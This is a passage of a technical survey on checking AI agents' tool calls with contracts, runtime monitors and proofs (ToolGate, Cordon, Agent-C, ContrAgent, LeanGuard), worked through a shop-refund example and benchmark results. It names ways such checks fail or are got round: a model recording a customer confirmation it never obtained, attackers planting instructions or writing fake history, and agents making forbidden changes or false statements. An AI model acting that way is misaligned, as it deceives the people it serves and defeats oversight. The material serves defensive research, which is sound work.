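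A compiler bug can't invalidate a proof about compiled code. But each proof covers only one compiled version, and many servers run on x86 processors, not RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, and describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V.

### Services whose code the caller can't see

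The shop's developers can verify their refund tool because they have its code, but a developer elsewhere whose agent calls the shop's server over the internet can't do the same. Suppose this developer has made 300 test refunds and all were correct. A second server that refunds correctly 300 times and then pays double would have given the same answers, so no proof based on those answers can show which server the developer is using. More tests wouldn't solve the problem, because a server could start paying double after any number of them.

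Tests can still support a statistical estimate. If each call independently had a 1% chance of failing, 300 correct calls in a row would have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1% if the test calls resembled the calls the agent will make. The estimate also assumes that the server treats test accounts like real ones and hasn't changed since the tests. Its operator controls both, and can install new code at any time without telling anyone.

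Publishing the source code doesn't fully solve this, because the caller can't confirm that the server is running the published version. Customers of hosted language models have the same problem, since a provider could secretly answer with a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a possible remedy. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a given reply. The caller downloads a short commitment to the model's weights and checks a proof for each request.

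FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. FlashProve also has a conformance problem of its own, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol in Lean and the running code all agree.

A shop could in principle use the same idea to prove that a particular refund program had produced a particular answer. If someone had also verified that program, the caller would have good reason to believe it had followed its contract. But the shop would have to produce the cryptographic proof, and the proof would not show that the customer's bank had received the money.

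Without the shop's cooperation, the caller can only monitor the results. After a refund of 25, the agent's host can look up the order and check that the refunded total has risen from 50 to 75. But if the lookup tool runs on the same server, the server could report 75 without having refunded anything. A bank statement would be better evidence because the server doesn't produce it.

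## Checking preconditions and postconditions at each call

A developer who can't verify a tool's code can still have software check each call against a contract. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests the precondition before each call and the postcondition after it, and they measured how much each check helps.

### How ToolGate handles a call

ToolGate maintains a record of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. Every tool has a contract modelled on a Hoare triple. Its precondition is a test on the record, and its postcondition is a test on the record and the tool's answer together. A task runs like this:

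1. ToolGate fills the record with facts from the user's request.
2. The model either answers the user or describes the kind of tool it needs.
3. A search finds the ten tools that best match this need, and a second model ranks them.
4. ToolGate goes down the list and skips any tool whose precondition is false.
5. For the first remaining tool, the model writes the arguments, and ToolGate makes the call.
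6. If the answer satisfies the postcondition, ToolGate adds it to the record and returns to step 2. Otherwise it discards the answer, bars that tool for the rest of the task and tries the next one on the list.

The paper also describes the choice of tool as random. ToolGate sets the probability of any tool whose precondition is false to zero and rescales the others so they sum to 1, as constrained decoding does with tokens. If three tools have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first tool's precondition is false, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4.

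In one worked example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns "sunny and 72 degrees", but its postcondition also requires a humidity reading, so ToolGate discards the result and gets a complete one from a second service. The first result would probably have satisfied the user, but an unnecessary weather lookup does no harm.

### Running a refund through the checks

Suppose the record contains the order number A17, 80 paid, 50 refunded and a requested amount of 25. The precondition is 0 < amount ≤ paid − refunded, which is true because 30 is left. The postcondition is that the answer reports a new total of refunded + amount, which is 75. What happens next depends on the shop's tool:

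| What the tool does | Total it reports | Postcondition | Total in the record | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 25 | 75 | true | 75 | 75 |
| Pays 50 | 100 | false | 50 | 100 |
| Pays 50 but reports 25 | 75 | true | 75 | 100 |
| Pays 25 but reports no total | none | false | 50 | 75 |

The last row is like the weather example, except that the discarded call has already moved money. ToolGate would try the next tool on its list, perhaps one named `refund_payment`. The record still contains a refunded total of 50, so a refund of 25 would pass the precondition again. The shop would then have refunded 100 on an order of 80, although both tools paid exactly what the agent requested. ToolGate makes this more likely by instructing the model to keep trying other tools when one fails.

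A request for 45 should fail the precondition, since only 30 is left. But in the published algorithm, ToolGate tests the precondition before the model writes the arguments. The record could contain an amount of 25, which would pass, and the model could then write 45 in the call. To enforce the refund limit, ToolGate has to check the amount in the call after the model writes it.

### Results on ToolBench and MCP-Universe

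Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate with four models on two benchmarks. ToolBench includes more than 16,000 web APIs, and in MCP-Universe, agents carry out tasks on real MCP servers. They used three of MCP-Universe's six domains, with 45 tasks in navigation, 33 on code repositories and 40 in financial analysis. They compared ToolGate with several other methods, including ReACT, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and ToolChain*, which searches through possible sequences of calls.

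On ToolBench's three groups of tasks, GPT-5.2 passed between 85.5% and 93.0% with ToolGate, between 82.8% and 90.5% with ToolChain*, and between 58.3% and 65.0% with ReACT. These are the average success rates over the three MCP-Universe domains, including versions of ToolGate with some checks removed:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0 | 38.0 |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5 | 34.5 |
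| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2 | 30.9 |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| ToolChain* | 51.5 | 34.2 |
| ReACT | 36.0 | 25.6 |

With GPT-5.2, ToolGate's lead over ToolChain* is only six or seven tasks out of 118, but ToolGate also led in every domain with the other three models. However, when a language model judged the quality of the solutions on one group of ToolBench tasks, DeepSeek's win rate was lower with ToolGate (81.3%) than with ToolChain* (88.8%).

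Removing the postconditions reduced GPT-5.2's performance more than twice as much as removing the preconditions did. Some of that drop may have little to do with contracts. When a postcondition fails, ToolGate tries another tool, so removing the postconditions also removed those extra attempts.

ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls on MCP-Universe:

| Check | Reason for rejection | Share of calls |
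|---|---|---|
| Precondition | invented value, such as a file ID | 8.4% |
| Precondition | schema or format error | 5.1% |
| Precondition | missing earlier step, such as getting permission | 4.1% |
| Postcondition | empty answer | 6.3% |
| Postcondition | answer that doesn't fit the request | 3.7% |
| Postcondition | inconsistent change to the record | 1.8% |

An ordinary schema validator could catch the format errors, and a single line of code could catch the empty answers, which services often return with a success code. These two problems account for 11.4 of the 29.4 points, or nearly two in five rejections. The invented IDs fall under preconditions even though they appear in a call's arguments, so the software in the experiments probably checked the arguments, unlike the published algorithm. The paper doesn't report how many acceptable calls ToolGate rejected, like the one in the weather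 example.

### Who wrote the contracts

The January version of the paper does not identify who or what wrote the contracts. It states only that the researchers used the tools' documentation "to extract structured functional representations". The appendices include the model's prompt for using tools, but no prompt for writing contracts and no account of anyone reviewing them. Because there are more than 16,000 APIs, a program probably wrote most of the contracts.

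The example contracts are simple. For a video search, the precondition is that the record contains a query, and the postcondition is that every result has a title and an address. Contracts like these would be easy to generate, but they are much weaker than the refund contract. Contracts inferred from documentation can be wrong, as the calendar search showed, so someone who wanted to reproduce ToolGate's results would need to know how the researchers made its contracts.

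*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a set of checks can fall short of what an agent needs. The study examined 496 places where 40 open-source agents call a language model. Its contracts cover the model's reply, not a tool's answer. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve, and a second derived a contract from that description without seeing the code. The researchers then compared this expected contract with the checks in the program, and people reviewed the results.

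In 82% of these places, the program ran checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met the whole expected contract. Postconditions had the highest gap rate, at 72%. Usually the program checked the right property, but only for some values or some paths through the code. For example, the research agent STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No.", but its code tests only whether the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" approves the topic. The expected contracts are a matter of judgment, so the exact percentages could change with other reviewers.

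### Checked triples and proved triples

Liu and colleagues claim "logical safety guarantees" for ToolGate. In Hoare logic, a proof derives the postcondition from the program's text. Course notes from the University of Washington describe this proof as a tree, with one inference rule for each kind of statement. ToolGate's rule for a tool call instead includes the postcondition among its assumptions, so a check at run time has to confirm that it holds. This avoids the need to read the tool's code, but it doesn't show in advance what the tool will do.

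The paper sketches a theorem that every step is safe if every contract is sound and the record is consistent at the start. A contract is sound if adding an accepted answer leaves the record consistent. A step is safe if any accepted answer satisfies the postcondition and ToolGate updates the record with that answer. ToolGate accepts an answer only if it satisfies the postcondition, so each step is safe by definition, whatever the tool does.

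The tool that paid 50 and reported 25 therefore causes no violation, because its answer satisfied the postcondition and the record is consistent. The shop has still refunded 100 on an order of 80. ToolGate guarantees that no answer enters the record unchecked, which gives the model better information to reason from and helps a developer find where a task went wrong. The previous section's proof about the refund code is stronger, because it rules out every run in which total refunds exceed the amount paid.

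The paper also writes its precondition filter in a way that changes its meaning. A weakest precondition, as Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* explains, is defined for a program and a postcondition Q, and the usual notation is wp(t, Q). ToolGate's main text has wp(t, P) instead, with the precondition in Q's place. Read literally, this would require the precondition to be true again after the call. For the refund limit, that means

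amount ≤ paid − (refunded + amount), which is the same as 2 × amount ≤ paid − refunded.

With 30 left, the largest permitted refund would be 15, and the tool would reject a proper request for 25. This is probably a slip, since an appendix defines the term for a condition on the record after the call. But the appendix's version of the filter requires the tool's answer to satisfy the postcondition, which ToolGate can't check before making the call. The algorithm tests only P, so a tool that passes the filter may still give a bad answer.

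### A failed postcondition after a payment

ToolGate can keep a bad answer out of its record, but the shop has already paid by then. More generally, *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always roll back an agent's own information by deleting it, but can only partly roll back changes to the outside world, depending on the action.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. That state must be completely recorded, the party undoing the change must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A refund fails the second requirement as soon as the money is in the customer's account, and the third once the customer sees it.

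Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and put 21.5% of them in the least reversible of five classes. The labels are AI-assisted drafts. One of the two reviewed a selection of 148 labels, also with AI assistance, and the new ratings matched 75 of them. In most of the other cases, the reviewer rated the tool less reversible than it was in the draft.

Instead of undoing an action, a system can compensate for it with another one. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order after a failure. To compensate for an excess refund, the shop would have to charge the customer again, which may require the customer's consent. Most systems don't attempt either approach, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

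Software can also delay the effect. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole task as one transaction:

1. Cordon makes reversible changes, such as file edits, on a separate copy.
2. It puts messages, payments and other external effects in an outbox without sending them.
3. It checks the planned changes and effects together, including how earlier results led to them.
4. If they pass, it applies the changes and sends the contents of the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

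Ordinary execution let through a policy violation in all 45 of the researchers' risky workflows. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. In the refund example, the outbox lets Cordon check the order, the amount and the customer before any money moves. Cordon can't check the shop's answer at that point, because the shop hasn't received the request yet, and it can't take the request back after sending it.

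A contract for a payment tool should therefore put as many conditions as possible before the call. If the postcondition still fails, the host should look up the order and update its record before letting any tool retry the refund. A weather tool doesn't need this precaution, so a system like ToolGate must identify which tools it can safely replace after a failure.

### Expiry times and exact values

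Some conditions on a call come from an earlier tool's answer. For example, the shop might return an approval code that expires after 60 seconds and that the agent must send back unchanged. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, call this an observation contract. If a service issues a value o at time s with a lifetime of τ, a later call satisfies the contract only if

s ≤ t < s + τ and o′ = o,

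where t is the time of the call and o′ is the value the agent sends. The benchmark, published in May, tests whether agents meet both conditions when no software enforces them on the agent's side. It uses a simulated clock and compares the values byte by byte through their hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data.

In one task, an agent receives three download links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that leaves the 10-second link until last reaches it after 16 seconds, which is too late. Starting with the 10-second link works, because the downloads then begin at 0, 8 and 16 seconds. In another task, a link contains a signed string of 256 characters, but the tool accepts only 200 characters of input. An agent that passes the link directly sends a truncated signature, and the server rejects it. The agent has to store the link and pass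 a short reference to it instead.

The researchers ran 38 model variants on 33 tasks, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 77.8%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 74.7%. The other proprietary models scored as low as 19.2%, and the best open model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 70.7%. Fifteen variants scored zero. Ten of them were base models, which are not trained to write tool calls, so their scores provide little evidence about expiry times or exact values.

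Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of runs and GPT-5.1 in 48.5%, although both have the same pretrained base. Many of GPT-5.1's failures involved wrong or altered values. A company that relies on the model to copy approval codes could therefore get less reliable results after upgrading. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may score higher.

Every model failed a task that required it to preserve an 8,192-byte link across a conversation. Explaining the error helped little. When the researchers retried 42 of GPT-5.1's failed runs, 6 succeeded without a hint, 8 when given the correct reason for the failure, and 5 when given a wrong one.

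Wang and colleagues recommend changes to the software around the model, such as expiry times that programs can read and references in place of long values. ToolGate's record could support both. It could store the shop's approval code with its expiry time, while the model wrote only a short reference such as `approval_1`. Just before the call, the host would check the clock and insert the exact code. The benchmark did not include agents with this kind of enforcement, so it is unknown how many of the failures this would prevent.

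## Enforcing rules about the order and history of calls

An approval code links a refund to an earlier call. Many business rules depend on earlier events too. For example, a shop might require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before refunding, or to refund an order at most once. The refund contract can't express either rule, because it compares the requested amount only with the shop's current records.

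Suppose 30 is left to refund on an order, and the customer asks for 10. The agent requests the refund, the connection drops before the answer arrives, and the agent requests it again. Both calls satisfy the contract, since 10 ≤ 30 and then 10 ≤ 20, so the customer receives 20. The contract also allows the same refunds whether or not the customer has confirmed, if the order totals are the same.

A developer could add a "confirmed" field and a refund counter to the records. This works, but Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that every new rule then needs its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

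Sometimes nobody knows the correct arguments until the task is under way. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include `send_money`, which would let the agent send any amount to anyone. The paper's policy requires the agent to read the transactions first, and permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed in them.

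### Previous, once and since

Temporal logic adds operators about time to ordinary logic. A monitor can use operators that look back over finished events, so it never has to predict what the agent will do. At any event in a history:

- **previous p** is true if p was true at the event just before.
- **once p** is true if p is true now or was true at some earlier event.
- **p since q** is true if q is true now, or if q was true earlier and p has been true at every event after that.

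A shop that wants a new confirmation for every refund could use this rule:

refund → previous (no refund since confirmed)

It permits a refund only if the customer has confirmed and no refund has run after that confirmation. To evaluate "no refund since confirmed", a monitor needs only the current event and the formula's last value. The formula is true if the customer confirms at this event, or if this event is not a refund and the formula was true at the event before. On a history of five events, this gives:

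| Event | once confirmed | no refund since confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent looks up the order | false | false |
| 2. The customer confirms a refund of 10 | true | true |
| 3. The agent looks up the order | true | true |
| 4. The refund runs | true | false |
| 5. The agent looks up the order | true | false |

The monitor allowed the refund at event 4 because the formula was true after event 3. If the agent now requests the refund again, the monitor refuses because the formula is false after event 5. A rule that used only "once confirmed" would allow the second refund and all later ones. The rule also needs "previous" because a refund makes "no refund since confirmed" false at its own event, so without "previous" the monitor would refuse every refund.

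The monitor does not need to store the events themselves. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) gives an algorithm that turns any formula of this kind into a monitor. The monitor's running time is proportional to the number of events, and its memory use depends only on the size of the formula. However, a shop with many orders needs a separate value for each order. Otherwise, a confirmation for one order would permit a refund on another.

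### Duties and missing records

A monitor that can only refuse calls can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations nothing can later repair. Schneider established this limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Basin (2012) notes that access rules based on history are safety properties, and both refund rules are of this kind.

An agent can break the rule "send a receipt after every refund" just by stopping. Until then, it can still send the receipt, so there is no call that the monitor should refuse. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) call such an unfulfilled requirement an open duty. Their system refuses the call that ends the task while a duty is open, and suggests a call that would help fulfil it. They found that without these suggestions, agents could get stuck repeating refused calls.

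The history must also contain the events that the rules mention. Kekatos and colleagues ran a monitor over recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in content that the agent reads. Using five general rules, such as one requiring approval before a payment, the monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o agents, but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every payment it recognized, and in the banking tasks it flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs.

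Rules that checked where a payee's details came from were better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary runs. But an attacker who could write into the history could make bad details look legitimate, and a simple version of the check then missed 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the specific lookup that returned them stopped this.

### The same rules in three systems

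Agent-C (December 2025), ContrAgent (September 2026) and LeanGuard (November 2026) all check an agent's calls against rules about history. In shortened notation, three of the shop's rules look like this:

| Rule | Agent-C | ContrAgent | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm before refunding | Before(refund, confirm) | (no refund until confirm) or never refund | once confirm |
| Refund at most once | not Seq(refund, refund) | always count(refund) ≤ 1 | not once refund |
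| Send a receipt after a refund | After(refund, receipt) | always (refund → eventually receipt) | no equivalent |

LeanGuard's operators refer only to past calls, so its policy can't require the agent to send a receipt after a refund. It could, however, refuse the next refund until the agent has sent the receipt for the last one.

The systems also differ in how they handle individual orders. Agent-C can require two calls to have the same `order_id`, and LeanGuard can restrict an operator to events about one order. ContrAgent's counter includes every refund in the session, so a per-order limit would need a separate contract for each order.

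### Agent-C: checking a call before it leaves the model

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, combine the rules with constrained decoding. Besides the operators in the table, Agent-C has Forall, for a condition on every call to a tool, and Exists, for a call that must happen at some point. Conditions can also refer to earlier answers and to the tools' current records. It handles a call as follows:

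1. The model writes a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument.
2. Once the arguments are complete, Agent-C looks up any records that the rules mention, such as the order's original payment method.
3. It adds the proposed call to the history and asks an SMT solver whether any continuation of this history satisfies all the rules.
4. If one exists, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call and has the model write another, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
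5. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C records an error message for it to read at the next step.

The third step allows for open duties, so a refund can pass before the agent has sent a receipt, because a receipt could still follow. A run can't end normally without one. The solver checks only what the rules allow, so it would also accept the refund when the email service is down.

Deleting part of the output requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose, so Agent-C prompts their models again instead. With Qwen3-8B, which supports both methods, deleting and rewriting led to 42.1% success on retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for prompting again, and used fewer tokens.

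A history complies with the rules if some continuation of it satisfies them. Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant history stays compliant after any call Agent-C returns, and that every run that ends normally is compliant. The proofs are written rather than computer-checked, cover the algorithm but not its code, and assume that no other process changes the tools' records.

They tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with simulated users:

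| Model and tasks | Compliant runs, unguarded | With Agent-C | Compliant successes, unguarded | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
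| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The theorem predicts full compliance. The higher success rates are harder to interpret, because a run counts as a success only if it also complies. An unguarded agent that issues the right refund without asking for confirmation counts as a failure. The table therefore doesn't show whether agents finished more tasks with Agent-C or finished a similar number but followed the rules more often.

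The researchers also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the user wants something forbidden, such as details of someone else's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 29.4% of these retail tasks without Agent-C, but no model did so in any task when Agent-C was used. The checks and rewriting increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

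Confirmations are a weak point because the model records them itself. For these tests, the researchers added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which only records the customer's approval in the history. If the model calls it without asking the customer, the history still contains a confirmation, and a refund can pass the check.

### ContrAgent: contracts as finite automata

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each contract into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If the service fails, the failure is reported as a violation of the assumption, not as the agent's fault.

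Both parts are temporal formulas. Their basic conditions are simple tests that need no language model, such as whether the agent called a tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls it has made. Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events arrive. The rule that every refund needs a new confirmation requires three states:

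| Current state | Customer confirms | Refund | Other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unused confirmation | go to "unused confirmation" | go to "violation" | stay |
| Unused confirmation | stay | go to "no unused confirmation" | stay |
| Violation | stay | stay | stay |

On the five-event history, the automaton moves to "unused confirmation" at event 2 and returns to its previous state at event 4. Another refund would lead to "violation", so the monitor rejects it. Software outside the automaton tracks amounts and counts, and passes it only the results of comparisons, such as whether the amount is within the limit. The automaton can therefore stay finite even though amounts have no upper bound.

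When ContrAgent refuses a call, it can suggest another or refer the decision to a person. It tracks open duties, reminds the agent of them at the end of the session, and reports a violation if the agent still doesn't fulfil them.

Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, if a contract's assumption holds over a complete session, checking the finished record finds a violation exactly when checking during the session would have found one. The proof covers the formulas but not the Python program that runs them. To save time, the program rewrites the remaining part of each formula after every event instead of building the whole automaton. As a result, it can recognize a violation later than the call that made compliance impossible.

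They tested enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of company procedures in seven areas, with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Prompting did worst on tasks with many rules. With ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks blocked by prompting fell to 45%, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

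However, when Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught only about 75% of them. The researchers attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts, not to errors in reading the events.

On recorded AgentDojo runs, ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% and interfered with only 0.8% of useful runs. This result is favorable partly because the contracts took their lists of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real company wouldn't have. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call for ContrAgent to refuse.

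The same contracts can grade finished runs. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt on every one of those tasks. Most of the gap between correct outcomes and rule compliance came from a rule against combining a tool call and a customer message in one turn. Without that rule, the model completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three areas correctly and without violations in all four attempts.

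### LeanGuard: a proved decision procedure

A correct rule can fail if the monitor has a bug. For example, if a programmer implements "since" but forgets to reset its value when a refund runs, the monitor will treat "no refund since confirmed" like "once confirmed" and allow a second refund. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) rules out such errors with a proof about the program that evaluates the rules.

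LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean. They combine ordinary checks, such as whether the order belongs to the customer, with previous, once and since, each of which can have a time window. A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids, and LeanGuard allows a call only if

(at least one permit is true) and (every requirement is true) and (no forbid is true) and (no check fails with an error).

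A permit could make `refund_order` available to the agent, and requirements could then cover the customer's identity, the confirmation and the amount. A general permit can't override an unmet requirement.

The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a policy refuses refunds on disputed orders, and an order's record has no entry for disputes. LeanGuard treats the missing entry as an error and refuses the refund, whereas a program that treated it as "not disputed" would pay.

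LeanGuard takes its evidence from the service's database and its own log, not from text that the model has read or written. It logs each permitted call before the tool runs. If the connection drops during a single-use refund, the log already contains the first call, and LeanGuard refuses the repeat. It accepts each confirmation only once and ties it to the exact action, arguments and state of the records, so a confirmation for 10 can't authorize 25.

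For the proof, Sankar and colleagues gave the policy language a second definition in LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic (Vin and Miller, 2025). The library's standard operators refer to later positions in a sequence, so the definition lists the history from newest to oldest. Moving forward along the list means moving back in time, so "once" becomes "eventually", "since" becomes "until", and "previous" becomes "next". They proved that, for every formula and history, LeanGuard's evaluator returns true exactly when the LeanLTL definition is true. Further theorems extend this result to the complete decision, including error handling.

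Lean checks these proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so individual calls don't need proofs. If an evaluator didn't reset "since", its result would differ from LeanLTL's after event 4 of the refund history, and the proof would fail. The theorem doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. A language model drafted the rules for the experiments, and people corrected them.

### Forbidden calls and task success on τ²-bench

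Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with LeanGuard, and once with LeanGuard and feedback. When LeanGuard blocked a call without feedback, the agent learned only that the call had not run. With feedback, the agent was also told which rule the call broke and given a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

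Unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden record-changing calls in 28 of 1,390 runs, while guarded agents executed none. The true number for unguarded agents may be much higher, because the researchers could not determine from the recordings whether customers had confirmed. LeanGuard stopped 338 calls partly or wholly because confirmation was missing.

LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across both guarded conditions. The researchers sorted these into five categories of violation, and a call can belong to several:

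| Category | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure | changing an order without the customer's approval | 572 |
| Invalid invocation | calling a tool that the agent doesn't have | 551 |
| Temporal incompatibility | cancelling a flight before looking up its details | 411 |
| Policy prohibition | cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 |
| State incompatibility | cancelling a flight that has already departed | 157 |

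Only two of these categories, invalid invocation and state incompatibility, are about the call's format and the current records alone. Most of the invalid calls came from telecom agents that tried to operate tools on the customer's phone.

The guard reduced task success:

| Tasks | Unguarded | LeanGuard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
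| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall drop without feedback is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), while the smaller drop with feedback could be (p = 0.21). But the average includes a larger loss of about eight points in retail. Qwen3.5-4B showed a similar pattern in a separate test with four runs per task, where retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0% with feedback. A LeanGuard rule that allows only one change to each retail order may contribute to the loss. The rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 158 of the stopped calls broke it.

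Feedback helped agents correct their calls. The number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Most refused actions were still never carried out properly, often because the agent had no permitted way to do so.

A language model that judged the same runs flagged a violation in 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of guarded runs with feedback. LeanGuard had allowed every call in those guarded runs. Some flags concerned requirements that the Lean policy left out, such as when to transfer a customer to a person. Other flags were wrong because the judge had no access to facts in the database. A few flags resulted from faulty confirmations, which a language model generated in these experiments in place of a real customer's screen.

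### Why ordinary tasks failed on DTap

DTap tests whether attackers can misuse an agent, either through direct requests or through instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues used seven of its 14 areas and gave the guarded agents feedback. These are the success rates for all five models together:

| | Unguarded | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
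| Indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Ordinary tasks failed mainly because the researchers gave the agents read-only permission. LeanGuard required explicit authority for every change, and also a confirmation for sensitive ones. The sessions contained neither, so the agents couldn't book a trip, place a trade or send an email, even when the request was legitimate.

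In 992 of the 1,918 ordinary cases that an agent solved without LeanGuard but not with it, LeanGuard first blocked the agent from registering a patient in the medical system, and most later steps failed because the patient didn't exist. In another 810, it first blocked some other change for lack of authority or approval. Only 103 cases began with a different kind of error, such as a tool whose effect LeanGuard couldn't determine. In the last 13, LeanGuard never intervened, and the runs differed by chance.

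Telecom gives the best evidence that LeanGuard can block attacks without blocking useful work, because ordinary tasks there rarely require changes. Direct attack success in telecom fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while ordinary task success stayed at about 75%. In travel, finance and legal work, no direct attacks or ordinary tasks succeeded. A monitor that refused every change would have prevented the same changes, so these results can't show how well LeanGuard would distinguish good changes from bad ones if the agent were allowed to make some.

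In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the guard allowed no calls that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false statement about a bill or a company policy. Among customer-service and travel attacks that depended only on the reply, the success rate fell modestly, from 41.0% to 30.2%.

### Repairing a refused call

LeanGuard can also search for a permissible version of a refused call without using the language model. It tries a list of up to 32 possible edits in order and returns the first one that Lean can prove makes the call comply with the policy. If an agent requests a refund of 45 when 30 is left, the search might propose 30. Someone has to specify in advance which edits preserve the user's intention, because a smaller refund is not always what the customer wants.

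The researchers ran this search on the 1,613 policy refusals from τ²-bench. Only 252 were caused by argument values. The others needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or had no acceptable fix. Lean proved a repair for 88 of the 252 (34.9%), in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and another 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

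The proof shows only that the policy allows the edited call, which may not solve the customer's problem. No agent received a repair, because the search ran after the sessions had ended. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent made the repaired call itself later in the session, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that many of the repairs were useful, but agents that correct themselves may also be better at the rest of the task.

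## Requiring a proof with every call

Agent-C, ContrAgent and LeanGuard all evaluate their rules themselves, so each rule has to be simple enough for a program to evaluate while the agent waits. Sankar and colleagues note that the agent in LeanGuard never writes Lean code or proofs. An agent could instead prove that its call is acceptable, so that the execution layer only has to check the proof.

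### Proof-carrying code

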